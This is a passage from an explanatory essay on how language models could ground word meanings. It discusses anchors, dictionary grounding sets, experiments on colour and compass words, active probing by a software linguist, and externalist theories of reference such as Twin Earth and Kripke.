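| two, not opposite each other | 3,628,800 | 1 |

An anchor for red fixes how far to turn the circle, but not whether to flip it. The flip that keeps red in place also keeps the opposite hue in place, so adding an anchor for that hue doesn't help. Adding an anchor for any of the other ten hues leaves only one pairing of words with hues. But the last column holds only if the learner can compare the hues themselves and knows that closer words stand for more similar colours. Without that knowledge, Newman's objection applies again.

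Adding more relations can remove the same ambiguity as adding an anchor. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), language models learned addition in two languages with different words for the same 113 numbers, which start again at zero after 112, like the hours on a clock. Multiplying every number by the same factor preserves all such sums. If 2 + 3 = 5, for example, doubling gives 4 + 6 = 10. There are 112 such relabellings, counting multiplication by 1. Anchoring any number except zero would leave only one of them, but anchoring zero would leave all 112, because zero times anything is zero.

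The models used closely overlapping internal representations for the answers in both languages but did not match the number words correctly. More examples of addition didn't help, but they were more likely to match the words correctly when the training data included further operations that ruled out the other relabellings. The experiment only matched one set of words with another, but it shows that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

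Real vocabularies and pictures match only approximately, so anchors also help a learner find the match. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a program that started with 15 known pairs of points in two models' vector spaces and used the shapes of the spaces to extend them to 300. For one of the hardest combinations of image and text models, Yin and colleagues reduced the error of their pooled search from 0.0198 to 0.0147 by adding ten captioned pictures. With 1,000 captioned pictures but no pool, the error was 0.0227.

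### How many words does a dictionary need?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad describes two versions of a puzzle about learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Someone who already speaks another language would find this difficult but might succeed, as people who decipher ancient scripts sometimes do, by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a *first* language would have nothing to draw on, and Harnad thinks the task would be impossible. He compares this second version to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

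Anchors would let the learner escape from the dictionary, and researchers have calculated how few would be enough. They call a set of words a *grounding set* if someone who knows those words can learn all the others by looking up definitions. Suppose a dictionary has four entries:

- ice: solid water
- water: liquid ice
- solid: not liquid
- liquid: not solid

A learner who understands "not" and knows "water" and "liquid" can look up "solid" and then "ice". If the learner knows "water" and "ice" instead, looking up "solid" or "liquid" doesn't help, because they are defined only by each other. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the set misses a circle, the learner can't learn any word in that circle, because each definition contains another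 unknown word from it. If the set includes a word from every circle, some unknown word always has a definition made up of known words, so the learner can eventually learn them all.

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, looked for the smallest grounding sets of four English dictionaries. They found sets of 373 and 452 words for two learners' dictionaries, and nearly minimal sets of 1,396 words for Merriam-Webster's and 1,094 for WordNet, a large database of English words. These sets contained 1.3% to 1.5% of the words they counted.

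The calculation simplifies the task by using only the first meaning of each word, treating a definition as an unordered list of words, and leaving out words such as "of" and "if". A learner would also need to know grammar, and the other meanings would create more circular definitions. *Language Writ Large* (2024), a later discussion of the same research, adds that lexicographers write definitions for adults. But Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume a learner who looks up one definition at a time. A learner who could compare the pattern of the whole dictionary with the world might need fewer anchors.

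The words that a dictionary most needs are not always easy to show in a picture. Each of the four dictionaries has a core of words whose definitions depend only on one another, and at least half of every smallest grounding set came from this core. Core words are common and people learn them early, but those in the smallest sets were less concrete than other core words. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, found a similar tendency in eight dictionaries after translating the definitions into a notation that separates some meanings of a word. As they removed words that the others could replace, the remaining concepts tended to be more abstract and learned earlier. They did not calculate the smallest grounding sets.

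Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reply that people can also learn some abstract words from examples, as when someone points to one event as a misfortune and another as good luck. This requires much more of the learner than recognising a coconut does.

### Bicycles without names

In the counting argument, the learner uses all the available structure. Glenberg and Mehta (2008), in *Constraint on covariation*, tested whether people can do something similar. They recorded 102 two-wheeled vehicles around a university campus, including road bikes, mopeds and motorcycles, and noted which of 29 features, such as a mirror or a visible chain, each one had. Students then saw each vehicle as a pattern of highlighted buttons on a screen, without the names of the vehicles or features, and had to learn which buttons went together.

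The 43 students who finished spent about half an hour on average studying the patterns and had to pass two tests on them. They then had to choose what they had been studying from six options: two-wheeled vehicles, furniture, mammals, single-celled organisms, geological features and objects in the sky. Only 5% chose vehicles, compared with 12% of 33 students who had not studied the patterns and were guessing. Those percentages represent about two people and four people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

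Glenberg and Mehta then revealed the names of most of the vehicles and 24 of the features, and asked about some of the rest. They counted an answer as correct if it belonged to the right broad kind, human-powered or motorised. Learners scored 50% on vehicles and 59% on features, against 47% and 53% for guessers. In another experiment, 40 new learners could see the names of three kinds of vehicle and 14 features the whole time they were studying. They scored 59% on vehicles and 64% on features, against 62% and 59% for 32 guessers. In both experiments, learners answered faster than guessers but not significantly more accurately.

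The tests on the patterns were not very demanding. Students passed by getting nine of twelve yes-or-no questions right, and could study and try again as often as they liked. In the first experiment they needed an average of eight attempts at the test on features. Someone guessing on every question would have about a 45% chance of passing within eight attempts, so some students may have known little of the structure.

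A perfect learner could have answered at least some of the later questions. If an unnamed feature is common among motorcycles and absent from road bikes, it is more likely to be "keys needed" than "thin spokes". So the experiments show that people find this information hard to use after half an hour of deliberate study, not that it is missing. Glenberg and Mehta acknowledge that they tested only one domain and that people might do better if they picked up the patterns without trying.

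They also argue that words occur together because of what they mean, so these patterns of co-occurrence can't give them their meaning. This is a reasonable point about what meaning is, but a learner could still infer meaning from the patterns, just as doctors diagnose diseases from the symptoms they cause.

### Compass points and colours

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave anchors to models that had already learned a great deal from text. They tested four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion. Each prompt showed the model small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word for the 1's position. If the examples covered "north", "east" and "northeast", the model had to name positions such as south and west. In principle these anchors are enough, because eight evenly spaced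 directions have the same kind of symmetry as the twelve hues, and north and east are not opposite each other.

For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue light. It contained the three primary and three secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as the reds. The model then had to name colours outside that region, such as navy blue.

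GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also used *rotated* worlds. They turned the whole compass or colour space, so that "north" might go with a 1 on the right-hand side, but all the relations between the words stayed the same. In *shuffled* worlds they assigned the names at random, which destroyed those relations. The table shows how often a model's first answer was correct for words that were missing from the examples:

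| | Compass: normal | Compass: rotated | Compass: shuffled | Colours: normal | Colours: rotated | Colours: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 11% | 10% | 5% | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 13% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 30% | 29% | 8% | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Random compass or colour word | 13% | 13% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

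GPT-3 did about as well in rotated worlds as in normal ones, and much worse in shuffled ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a memorised table of colours and codes could hardly explain this, because the rotated pairs were new. The smaller models did no better than guessing on the compass task, and often gave the wrong kind of answer. The smallest gave the right kind 53% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-3.

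Part of the colour result has a simpler explanation. Patel and Pavlick accepted "red" as an answer for "deep tuscan red", so a model could get navy blue right by finding the closest code in the prompt and copying its name, "blue". Copying works equally well in a rotated world. It can't explain the whole result, because when Patel and Pavlick accepted only the exact name, scores were lower but the trends were the same. GPT-3's answers were also closer to the correct colour than random colour names were, with an average RGB distance of 96 compared with 175.

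*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from this experiment that the structure learned from text is isomorphic to the structure of the domain. Patel and Pavlick say only that the two might be nearly isomorphic, which fits better with the fact that the model got most of its first answers wrong.

Later tests of direction words don't repeat this design, in which a model gets a few anchors in a rotated world and has to work out the rest. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions with eight possible directions. None was completely reliable, but the four best were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) includes a rotation task in eight languages, on which GPT-4o passed 1.9% of the English items and 26.9% of the Korean ones.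 GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026. Without a newer test of the same design, we can infer little from the effect of size in 2022 about how well current models would do.

The students and GPT-3 had very different tasks. GPT-3 had learned how "north" relates to "south" from a huge amount of text before it saw any anchors, while the students had to learn the relations during the experiment. GPT-3 also had the grid or colour code in its prompt, whereas in the first test the students had to compare the buttons with what they remembered about vehicles, furniture and mammals. These differences make the results compatible. Structure doesn't help a learner that has barely acquired it, but a large model can use some of the structure it has acquired to learn more from a few anchors.

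Neither experiment connected a word to a thing. The students already knew what bicycles were, and GPT-3 matched colour words with numbers. Someone who has never seen red can learn that "red" goes with (255, 0, 0).

### What does a labelled picture show?

The counting argument assumes that an anchor gives the learner exactly one object. A photograph labelled "rabbit" may also show grass, an ear and a patch of brown. More photographs will rule out the grass and the ear as meanings, because some will show a rabbit without them. But as with Quine's "gavagai", no number of photographs can settle whether the word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. This confusion would matter little in practice, because the learner would still point to the right place in a picture.

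*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) traces to St. Augustine the idea that children learn words when adults point at things and name them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that pointing helps only a learner who already divides the scene into objects and properties. Bylinina adds that, according to research on infants, newborns have some ability to do this. A learner with a built-in preference for whole objects would take "rabbit" to mean rabbits and would probably be right, but that preference would not have come from pictures.

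Bylinina also tested what pictures contribute to a small language model trained on about ten million words. Before training, words that labelled parts of images got starting vectors calculated from those parts by image models that had never processed any text. The language model was then trained on text alone.

The pictures had a small but lasting effect. The model preferred the sensible sentence in pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green" two to three percentage points more often than a model with random starting vectors did. It did no better on grammar tests. The gain can't be traced to the words that had pictures, because these were also the most common words. After an adjustment for frequency, pairs of nouns with and without pictures improved by about the same amount. The experiment shows that some visual information survives text-only training, but it doesn't show that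 the model linked the word "cucumber" to the vegetable.

### Are pixels just more symbols?

A deeper objection is that a photograph reaches a computer as a list of numbers, which need an interpretation as much as words do. Searle made this point in 1980 against the suggestion that a robot with a camera would understand Chinese. He imagined that some of the symbols given to the man in his Chinese room thought experiment came from the camera. The man would have more symbols to sort but still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

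The relabelling argument also applies to pictures. Suppose a model trains on photographs of two cities, in which pixel pattern P always comes with the name "a" and pattern Q always comes with the name "b". In our world, "a" names Rome, which produces P, and "b" names Oslo, which produces Q. In an imaginary world, "a" names Oslo and "b" names Rome, but light and cameras work so differently that Oslo produces P and Rome produces Q. The model would get exactly the same training data in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the data don't favour either. More photographs would not help if they were also the same in both worlds.

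The reply is that a camera's signal is more than another symbol, because the scene in front of the camera causes it. Suppose the trained model's camera faces Rome in our world. The model receives P and correctly answers "a". In the other world, Oslo produces P, so the model answers "a" when its camera faces Oslo, which is correct there. The model can't distinguish the two worlds, but it gives the right answer in both. A text-only learner would be right in one language and wrong in the other.

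The correct answers depend on the causal link, not just the data. If someone rewired the camera after training so that Rome produced Q, the model would call Rome "b", even though its memory hadn't changed. The link only has to exist; the model doesn't need a true description of it. Lewis made this point in reply to the objection that causation is "just more theory".

On this reply, the objection is partly right. As evidence about which world the model is in, the pixels only extend the pattern in the words. But they also connect the model to its surroundings, so its words vary with what is there. The octopus lacked that connection, which it needed for the practical task of picking out the coconut.

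The colour codes in Patel and Pavlick's experiment do less to fix what colour words refer to than a camera image does. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) separate a system's own mechanisms from interpretations supplied by an evaluator. By this standard, the people reading the results supply the step from (255, 0, 0) to the colour red, because nothing in GPT-3 carried it out. A system with a camera can include every step from light to word.

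Harnad accepts the causal reply only in part. He calls the relation between an object and the sensory copy it leaves in an observer a "purely causal connection", but says the copy does not mean the object, just as a camera image does not. He thinks a system also needs names it can combine into sentences, and learned detectors that pick out the features that distinguish horses, for example, from everything else. Attaching a camera to a finished system of symbols would not provide most of this.

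Current image models do learn detectors of this kind, but a model with a camera may still rely mostly on words. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six models pictures and texts that contradicted each other. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. In a test with a robot, they added a visual tag that identified the task to every frame of the training data. The robot's model never learned to use the tag, because the written instructions already identified the task. A captioned photograph can fail to fix what words refer to for the same reason, if the model can predict the caption from the surrounding words without using the picture.

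## Does interaction remove the ambiguity?

A learner trained on captioned photographs depends on the photographs it is given. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow because its pictures of wolves had snow in the background. More such pictures would not have corrected the mistake, but a picture of a wolf on grass would have exposed it, and a learner that could ask for pictures could have asked for one like that.

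### Choosing the case that matters

Suppose a learner is trying to find out what "zumu" means and has so far heard it only for fast red triangles. "Red and fast" fits, and so does "red and triangular". Every scene in this small world shows one to four triangles or circles, all red or all blue, and all fast or all still, so there are 32 possible scenes. The two meanings disagree about only eight of them, the four with fast red circles and the four with still red triangles. A learner who watches random scenes therefore has a one-in-four chance each time of seeing a scene that separates the meanings, and the chance that both survive n scenes is

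(3/4)ⁿ

This is about 6% after ten scenes and 0.3% after twenty. A learner who can choose the scenes can ask for a fast red circle and know the answer after that one scene.

Here choosing only saves time. It matters much more when the scenes that would separate the possible meanings don't occur on their own. If every red triangle the learner sees happens to be fast and every red circle happens to be still, the learner will never find out what "zumu" means by watching, but could still find out by stopping a triangle.

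When there are more than two candidate meanings, the best question is the one that divides them most evenly. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of them, so no strategy is guaranteed to identify one of 32 meanings in fewer than five answers.

### A linguist made of software

Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, tested this difference in the world of 32 scenes. They call any undetected mistranslation a kangaroo, after the untrue story that Captain Cook's expedition asked for an animal's name and wrote down the answer to some other question.

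They invented two vocabularies that divide the scenes differently. The first has separate words for shape, colour and motion. The second has four words that each combine a colour with a motion, such as "zumu" for red and fast, two words for odd and even numbers, and none for shape. Language models acted as native speakers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 using the first vocabulary and GPT-4o-mini the second. A conventional program played the linguist and had to work out the six words of the second vocabulary. It started with 32 candidate meanings for each word, consisting of eight single features and 24 pairs, and proceeded as follows:

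1. Show the speaker a scene and note which words it uses. For each word, cross out every candidate that gives the wrong answer for that scene.
2. Show pairs of scenes that differ in one feature, to see whether the word comes and goes with it.
3. Before each further scene, record a prediction about whether the word will occur, then check it. The active version picks the scene that splits the surviving candidates most evenly, and the other version picks at random.
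4. Accept a translation if every prediction in the round was correct and at least one pair in step 2 made a difference.
5. In a recovery round, test the remaining words again with their shortened lists, and require at least one scene in which the word occurs.

The program also withdraws an accepted translation that later fails a prediction. The table gives averages over 50 runs for each version, out of six words:

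| Version | Correct | Mistranslated | Unresolved | Exchanges with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.18 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 53.6 |
| Random, with recovery round | 4.36 | 0.26 | 1.38 | 58.4 |
| Active | 4.06 | 0 | 1.94 | 53.6 |
| Active, with recovery round | 4.72 | 0 | 1.28 | 59.5 |

Of the 50 runs with random scenes and no recovery round, 12 contained a mistranslation, compared with none of the runs with active choice and a recovery round. Active choice alone settled slightly fewer words, because a failed prediction corrects the list but also blocks acceptance. The recovery round then accepted 33 more translations, all correct. After random probing, it accepted only ten, and one was wrong. The program had translated "zumu" as red and triangular because the only scene in that round that used the word showed a fast red triangle, which fits both that meaning and the correct one.

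In these 200 runs, a simple program that applied the vocabulary perfectly replaced GPT-4o-mini. Ten runs of the full method with the real model gave exactly the same results as with the program. The experiment therefore tests the linguist's method and provides little evidence about language models.

If the speaker is truthful, the linguist never crosses out the true meaning, so every mistranslation in the table came from choosing the wrong one of the remaining candidates. A random prober that reported its whole list would have made no mistranslations, but its dictionary would have given several meanings for some words. Choosing probes actively shortens the list, leaving less to guess.

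### Traps and noise

Cordella and Cappelli then chose examples that also fit a false meaning. In one test, the early examples of "zumu" came only from the 24 scenes for which "red and fast" and "red and triangular" are both true or both false. The full method could still construct the other scenes, and it rejected the false meaning in all 50 runs, after about 41 exchanges on average. It identified the correct meaning in 28 runs and left the word unresolved in 22. A second test used 16 scenes in which odd numbers of shapes were always still and even numbers always moved. The method rejected "still" as the meaning of the word for odd after about 13 exchanges.

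Two passive learners fell into both traps every time, but the score of 50 out of 50 exaggerates their weakness. One considered only single features, so it could never have got "zumu" right. The other eliminated candidate meanings correctly but then had to choose among those left. The true and false meanings were equally simple, and its fixed tie-breaking rule happened to pick the false one. A different rule might have picked the true one every time without any more evidence.

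In a harsher version, the separating scenes did not exist. For "zumu", the full method accepted a list of two meanings in nine runs and abstained in 41. Cordella and Cappelli call the first outcome *underdetermined*, which means that the program has accepted a translation and its list includes the true meaning along with at least one other. For the word for odd, the method abstained in all 50 runs, because any two available scenes that differed in whether the number was odd or even also differed in motion. Both outcomes reflect the remaining uncertainty better than a guess does, although the passive learners could not return a list.

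Noise is more dangerous because it can make the linguist rule out the true meaning. When each word had a 2% chance of wrongly appearing or disappearing, the full method made no mistranslations in 50 runs, but the average number of correct words fell from 4.72 to 3.54. At 10%, it averaged 1.16 correct words and made five mistranslations in total. Cordella and Cappelli stress that it mostly abstained, but about one in thirteen of the words it did translate was wrong.

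### Meanings that nobody listed

The designers gave the linguist program its 32 candidate rules, which did not include the right one for two further words. "Nur" applies when a scene has more objects than the one before, and "gumo" applies to an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. The program rejected every candidate and left both words unresolved in all 30 runs. Cordella and Cappelli then gave a language model the record and had it suggest new rules, which the program tested like the others. The program solved 18% of these cases with suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72% with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and again accepted no wrong translation.

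A learner can therefore discover that its list is too short, but only if the missing meaning differs from each listed one in at least one scene. Quine's odd candidates don't meet this condition. "Undetached part of something red and fast" fits exactly the same scenes as "red and fast", so if the designers had listed it, it would have passed every test. Cordella and Cappelli acknowledge that they capture only one form of Quine's problem, within a finite world they built themselves.

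The linguist also had a good deal of help interpreting each scene, which it received already sorted into colour, shape, motion and odd or even number, the same features the designers had used to make the vocabularies. It learned to connect "zumu" with the entries "red" and "fast" in its records, but the designers supplied the connection between those entries and anything red or fast.

### When every test gives the same result

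Active choice can't separate two interpretations that agree on the result of every possible test. To see why, let aₜ be what the learner does at step t, oₜ what it then observes, and hₜ everything that happened before. If the learner's world contains Language 1, the probability of the whole record is the product, over all steps, of

P(aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, Language 1)

The first factor describes the learner's own strategy. It is the same for Language 2, because the learner decides what to do from the record alone. It therefore cancels in the likelihood ratio:

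P(record | Language 1) / P(record | Language 2) = Π [P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, Language 1) / P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, Language 2)]

The symbol Π means we multiply the fractions for all the steps. A good strategy leads the learner to steps where the fraction is far from 1. If no action in any situation leads to such a step, the ratio stays at 1.

Interaction leaves the ambiguity in place if the world has a symmetry that also preserves the results of the learner's actions. Suppose a robot faces two boxes and hears people call one of them "dax". In our world, its first motor command moves the left arm, which opens the left box, and "dax" names that box. In a mirror-image world, the same command moves the right arm, which opens the right box, "dax" names the right box, and the camera image is reversed too. The robot gets the same signals in both worlds, so it cannot find out by experiment which one it is in. But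 if someone asks it to open the dax, it sends the first command and opens the correct box in either world. As with the camera that faces Rome or Oslo, the remaining ambiguity does no practical harm.

### Talk, ratings and actions

Current AI systems interact in several ways, and what each could add about reference depends on what the replies depend on.

In a text conversation, the learner chooses which text it will see next, but it still sees only text. Suppose it can write to the speakers of Language 1 or Language 2, and it asks which city "a" is. Both communities will answer "the warm one". They mean different cities, but if their habits of answering also match, the conversation will look the same with either one, however long it goes on.

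Conversation is more useful to a learner that already knows most of the language. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents developed their own terms while working together. Newcomers who replaced an agent often asked their partner what a term meant, and the partner could explain it in words they both knew. Newcomers asked about half as many questions about compound terms with each increase in how much of the earlier conversation they could read. *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025) removes the shared vocabulary by having a model converse with a bot that understands only an invented language. The model can find out which messages work, but the replies alone don't connect any of the words to an object.

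Two experiments with small models suggest that dialogue and feedback don't automatically improve even ordinary language skills. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a model trained on dialogue did worse on almost every standard test than one trained on a broader collection of text. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a teacher scored a model's stories. The model became better at keeping track of characters and objects, but most of its other test results barely changed. Neither experiment tested whether the models could connect a word to a thing.

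Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rating depends on whether a person found the answer true or helpful, which is information from outside the text. But if the question is "Which city is warm?", people in both communities will approve of "a" and reject "b", so the ratings are the same too. Bender and Koller suggest richer records of interaction, such as conversations recorded with the listener's eye movements. These could distinguish the two languages, because a listener who hears "a" and glances at a picture of Rome shows which city they think the speaker means.

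A model that uses tools gets feedback from its own actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it, which gives it feedback on its use of "file" and "delete". These words suit a computer program unusually well because the file is in a computer and the agent's command changes it. To get such feedback on "coconut", the agent would need a robot's arm and camera. A robot could hold up one fruit after another and ask whether each was a coconut. This is Cordella and Cappelli's method, but with real objects and without a ready-made list of features.

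The textbook adds that the agent receives most of its feedback as text, and that this feedback permanently changes the model only if developers use it for further training. It also says that no known test had examined whether acting changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

### Does a learner need company?

Bender and Koller argue that children learn language through contact with other people, and that we shouldn't expect machines to learn it without such contact. They cite a remark in a 1976 study that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. In a later experiment, brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker taught infants from English-speaking homes to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds, but television and radio did not.

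They emphasize *joint attention* most, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who shared their attention, but not from someone who said it from behind a screen. Toddlers also had larger vocabularies if their caregivers more often named what the child was already looking at.

The 2023 reply to Bender and Koller that used the example of a radio with a camera accepts that a language needs a community to arise. But it argues that a learner doesn't have to take part in that community, since people also learn languages from books and videos, and some studies report that two-year-olds learn words from television. It adds that infants pay far more attention to people than to objects, which could explain the Mandarin result.

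Adults who learn from a book already have a first language, so they are poor evidence about a learner who starts without one. But the evidence from children doesn't show that the necessary information is available only through interaction. The children who failed to learn from television had pictures as well as words, and they either couldn't use the pictures or didn't try. Joint attention helps by showing the child which of the many things in view a word refers to. A recording that showed where the speaker was looking would contain the same clue, and a machine could learn from it without interacting with anyone.

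Taking part still helps because the learner can test a guess. Rane and colleagues point out that people keep adjusting their concepts to one another as they talk, which is crucial for clearing up misunderstandings when they solve a problem together. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to adapt in the same way.

Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke study a more radical case, in which the learners start with no language and have to create one. In their 2026 paper with Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, they trained groups of small neural networks on a naming game. Two agents see the same few items, such as colours or photographs of faces. The speaker prefers a word that fits its target much better than it fits the other items, and the listener has to pick the target. If the listener succeeds, the speaker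 becomes more likely to use that word again. If the listener fails, it learns which item was meant. In both cases, the listener also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of word.

No agent can see another's internal state, and none has seen any human language. The agents still settled on shared words over many games in changing pairs, even in large groups. Languages on which the agents agreed more closely were also easier to learn.

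The game avoids some of the hard problems. The items are already separated, so no agent has to work out whether a word means a face or part of one, and after every failure the listener in effect gets a labelled example. The agents also only need to agree enough to win. If the blue item were always the darkest in view, they would win equally often whether a word meant "blue" or "darkest".

But these agents create uses for their words rather than discover what existing words refer to. Before the first game, any word could end up with any use. If we swapped two words in every agent's vocabulary at once, the group would play exactly as well as before. Only the history of their games explains why they use one word for a colour and not the other.

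## Can words refer even if no reader of the text could tell to what?

On Putnam's Twin Earth, the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. Suppose that the people of Earth and Twin Earth have built powerful computers but have not yet discovered chemistry, and that their libraries match letter for letter. A company on each planet trains a language model on the whole library. The two companies happen to choose the same design, the same random starting values and the same order of texts, so their computers perform the same calculation. The models therefore end up with identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output.

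Both models complete "The river is full of" with "water". Does the word refer to the same liquid each time?

According to *externalism*, text alone doesn't determine what words refer to, because a word's reference depends partly on its causal and social history. The people who wrote Earth's library drank and swam in H₂O, while those who wrote Twin Earth's drank and swam in XYZ. If the models' words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in the output of the model trained on Earth's library and to XYZ in the output of the other. An engineer who compared the two models' files would find them identical, because the models differ only in where their training text came from.

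Languages 1 and 2 also produce identical models. On the externalist view, "a" in the first model's output names Rome and "a" in the second's names Oslo, although neither the models nor their readers could identify the city from the text. A word can therefore have a definite referent even if a learner doesn't have enough evidence to identify it. Externalists reject Quine's premise that only speakers' behaviour determines reference, and they can agree with Lewis that nobody has to know what does determine it.

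The people on the two planets can't detect the difference either. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the two groups' words still referred to different liquids from the start. When scientists found out that water is H₂O, they learned something about water and did not give the word a new meaning.

### A history that comes with the text

The thought experiment assumes that a word can pass from people to a model and keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen defend this possibility with the example of Luke, a friend who sends a text message about the mathematician Peano. Luke has read one article about Peano, a single sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he repeats this in his message. In fact the logician Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's message is false because he is talking about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's information, he would be talking about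 Gödel and his message would be true.

Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. A chain of earlier uses of the name connects him to Peano. A model could train on the same sentence and produce the same falsehood. Bender and Koller treat the training text as bare form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use". The model can't discover those histories, but Luke doesn't know the history of the name either.

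They don't conclude that the model's words definitely refer, because the chain has to be of the right kind, and this may require the model to belong to the community that uses the word. They count its fluent conversation as evidence, though not proof, that it belongs.

In another thought experiment, Izzy spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that he controls with his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange sensible messages. Most people would accept that he can refer to Peano. The case shows that isolation from things does not by itself prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, and he can presumably intend to talk about whoever others call "Peano". Critics doubt that a model can have such an intention.

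### Water or oxygen?

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't in general explain what it refers to. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to pick out a relevant difference. Suppose John develops paresis, a disease that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. His untreated syphilis explains why he developed paresis and two healthy friends did not. But only about one untreated patient in ten develops paresis, so it doesn't explain why John did and another untreated patient didn't.

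The history of the word "water" has a similar limit. It includes H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why our word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. It does not explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone named also contained oxygen.

An externalist might add that we defer to chemists, and that chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. Ostertag answers that chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water. Even at work, they may mean ordinary water when they need a warm bath for a reaction, and something much more exact in an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

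Causal theories face the same difficulty with "cat", and it affects people as much as machines. Nobody thinks our word "water" refers to oxygen, so something besides causal contact must have determined what it refers to, perhaps that people wanted a word for the liquid. If so, a model that takes over their word doesn't have to separate water from oxygen again, just as Luke doesn't have to separate Peano from everyone else who was in the room when Peano got his name. Ostertag's objection shows that history doesn't fully explain reference, but it leaves open whether a model can inherit a reference that people have fixed.

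Ostertag's second objection is about inheritance. The American philosopher Saul Kripke, whose *Naming and Necessity* did most to establish the causal account of names, held that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if the intentions are unnecessary, but he doubts that either condition holds.

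### Passing a name on

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words can refer anyway. He separates two parts of Kripke's account. People *fix* the reference of a name when they introduce it, for example by naming a baby, and then *transmit* it from speaker to speaker. Koch argues that models mostly need only to transmit reference.

Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a name's reference because someone could, for example, hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark, taking the sound without the reference. Koch infers that the intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Something has to do this when a speaker first learns the name. Afterwards it is enough that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently, because people usually say "Obama" without forming any intention about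 the name. Koch argues that training does this for a model, since it makes the model use words as the people who wrote its training texts used them.

He extends the argument to words for kinds. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as certain samples in the actual world, and later speakers can use the word without having seen the samples. The same holds for "gold" and "tiger", and for words for social kinds, such as "money".

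Koch also considers Gareth Evans's rival causal theory, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. For a model, that information would be its data about the words that surround the name. In the case of the twin models, suppose the company on Earth loses its file and installs a copy of the one from Twin Earth. On Evans's theory, the model's "water" at first refers to XYZ, because its data came from people who dealt with XYZ. If the company keeps training it on new books from Earth, H₂O will eventually become the main source and the reference will change, even if the model's answers about water stay the same.

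Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' words refer but rejects Koch's argument. Koch writes that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Green points out that a person can look at a beach ball and call it red, or use words to apologise, and that Koch's models can do neither. He also thinks Koch overlooks intentions people have without being aware of them. If a woman mentioned Obama several times and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him.

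The point about the beach ball does little to weaken Koch's argument, which only needs the reference to stay the same, and it can even when the use differs. A person blind from birth can't describe a ball as red by looking at it, but her word "red" still refers to red. The point about unnoticed intentions is stronger, because it suggests that whenever human speakers use a word, they have something that Koch's models lack.

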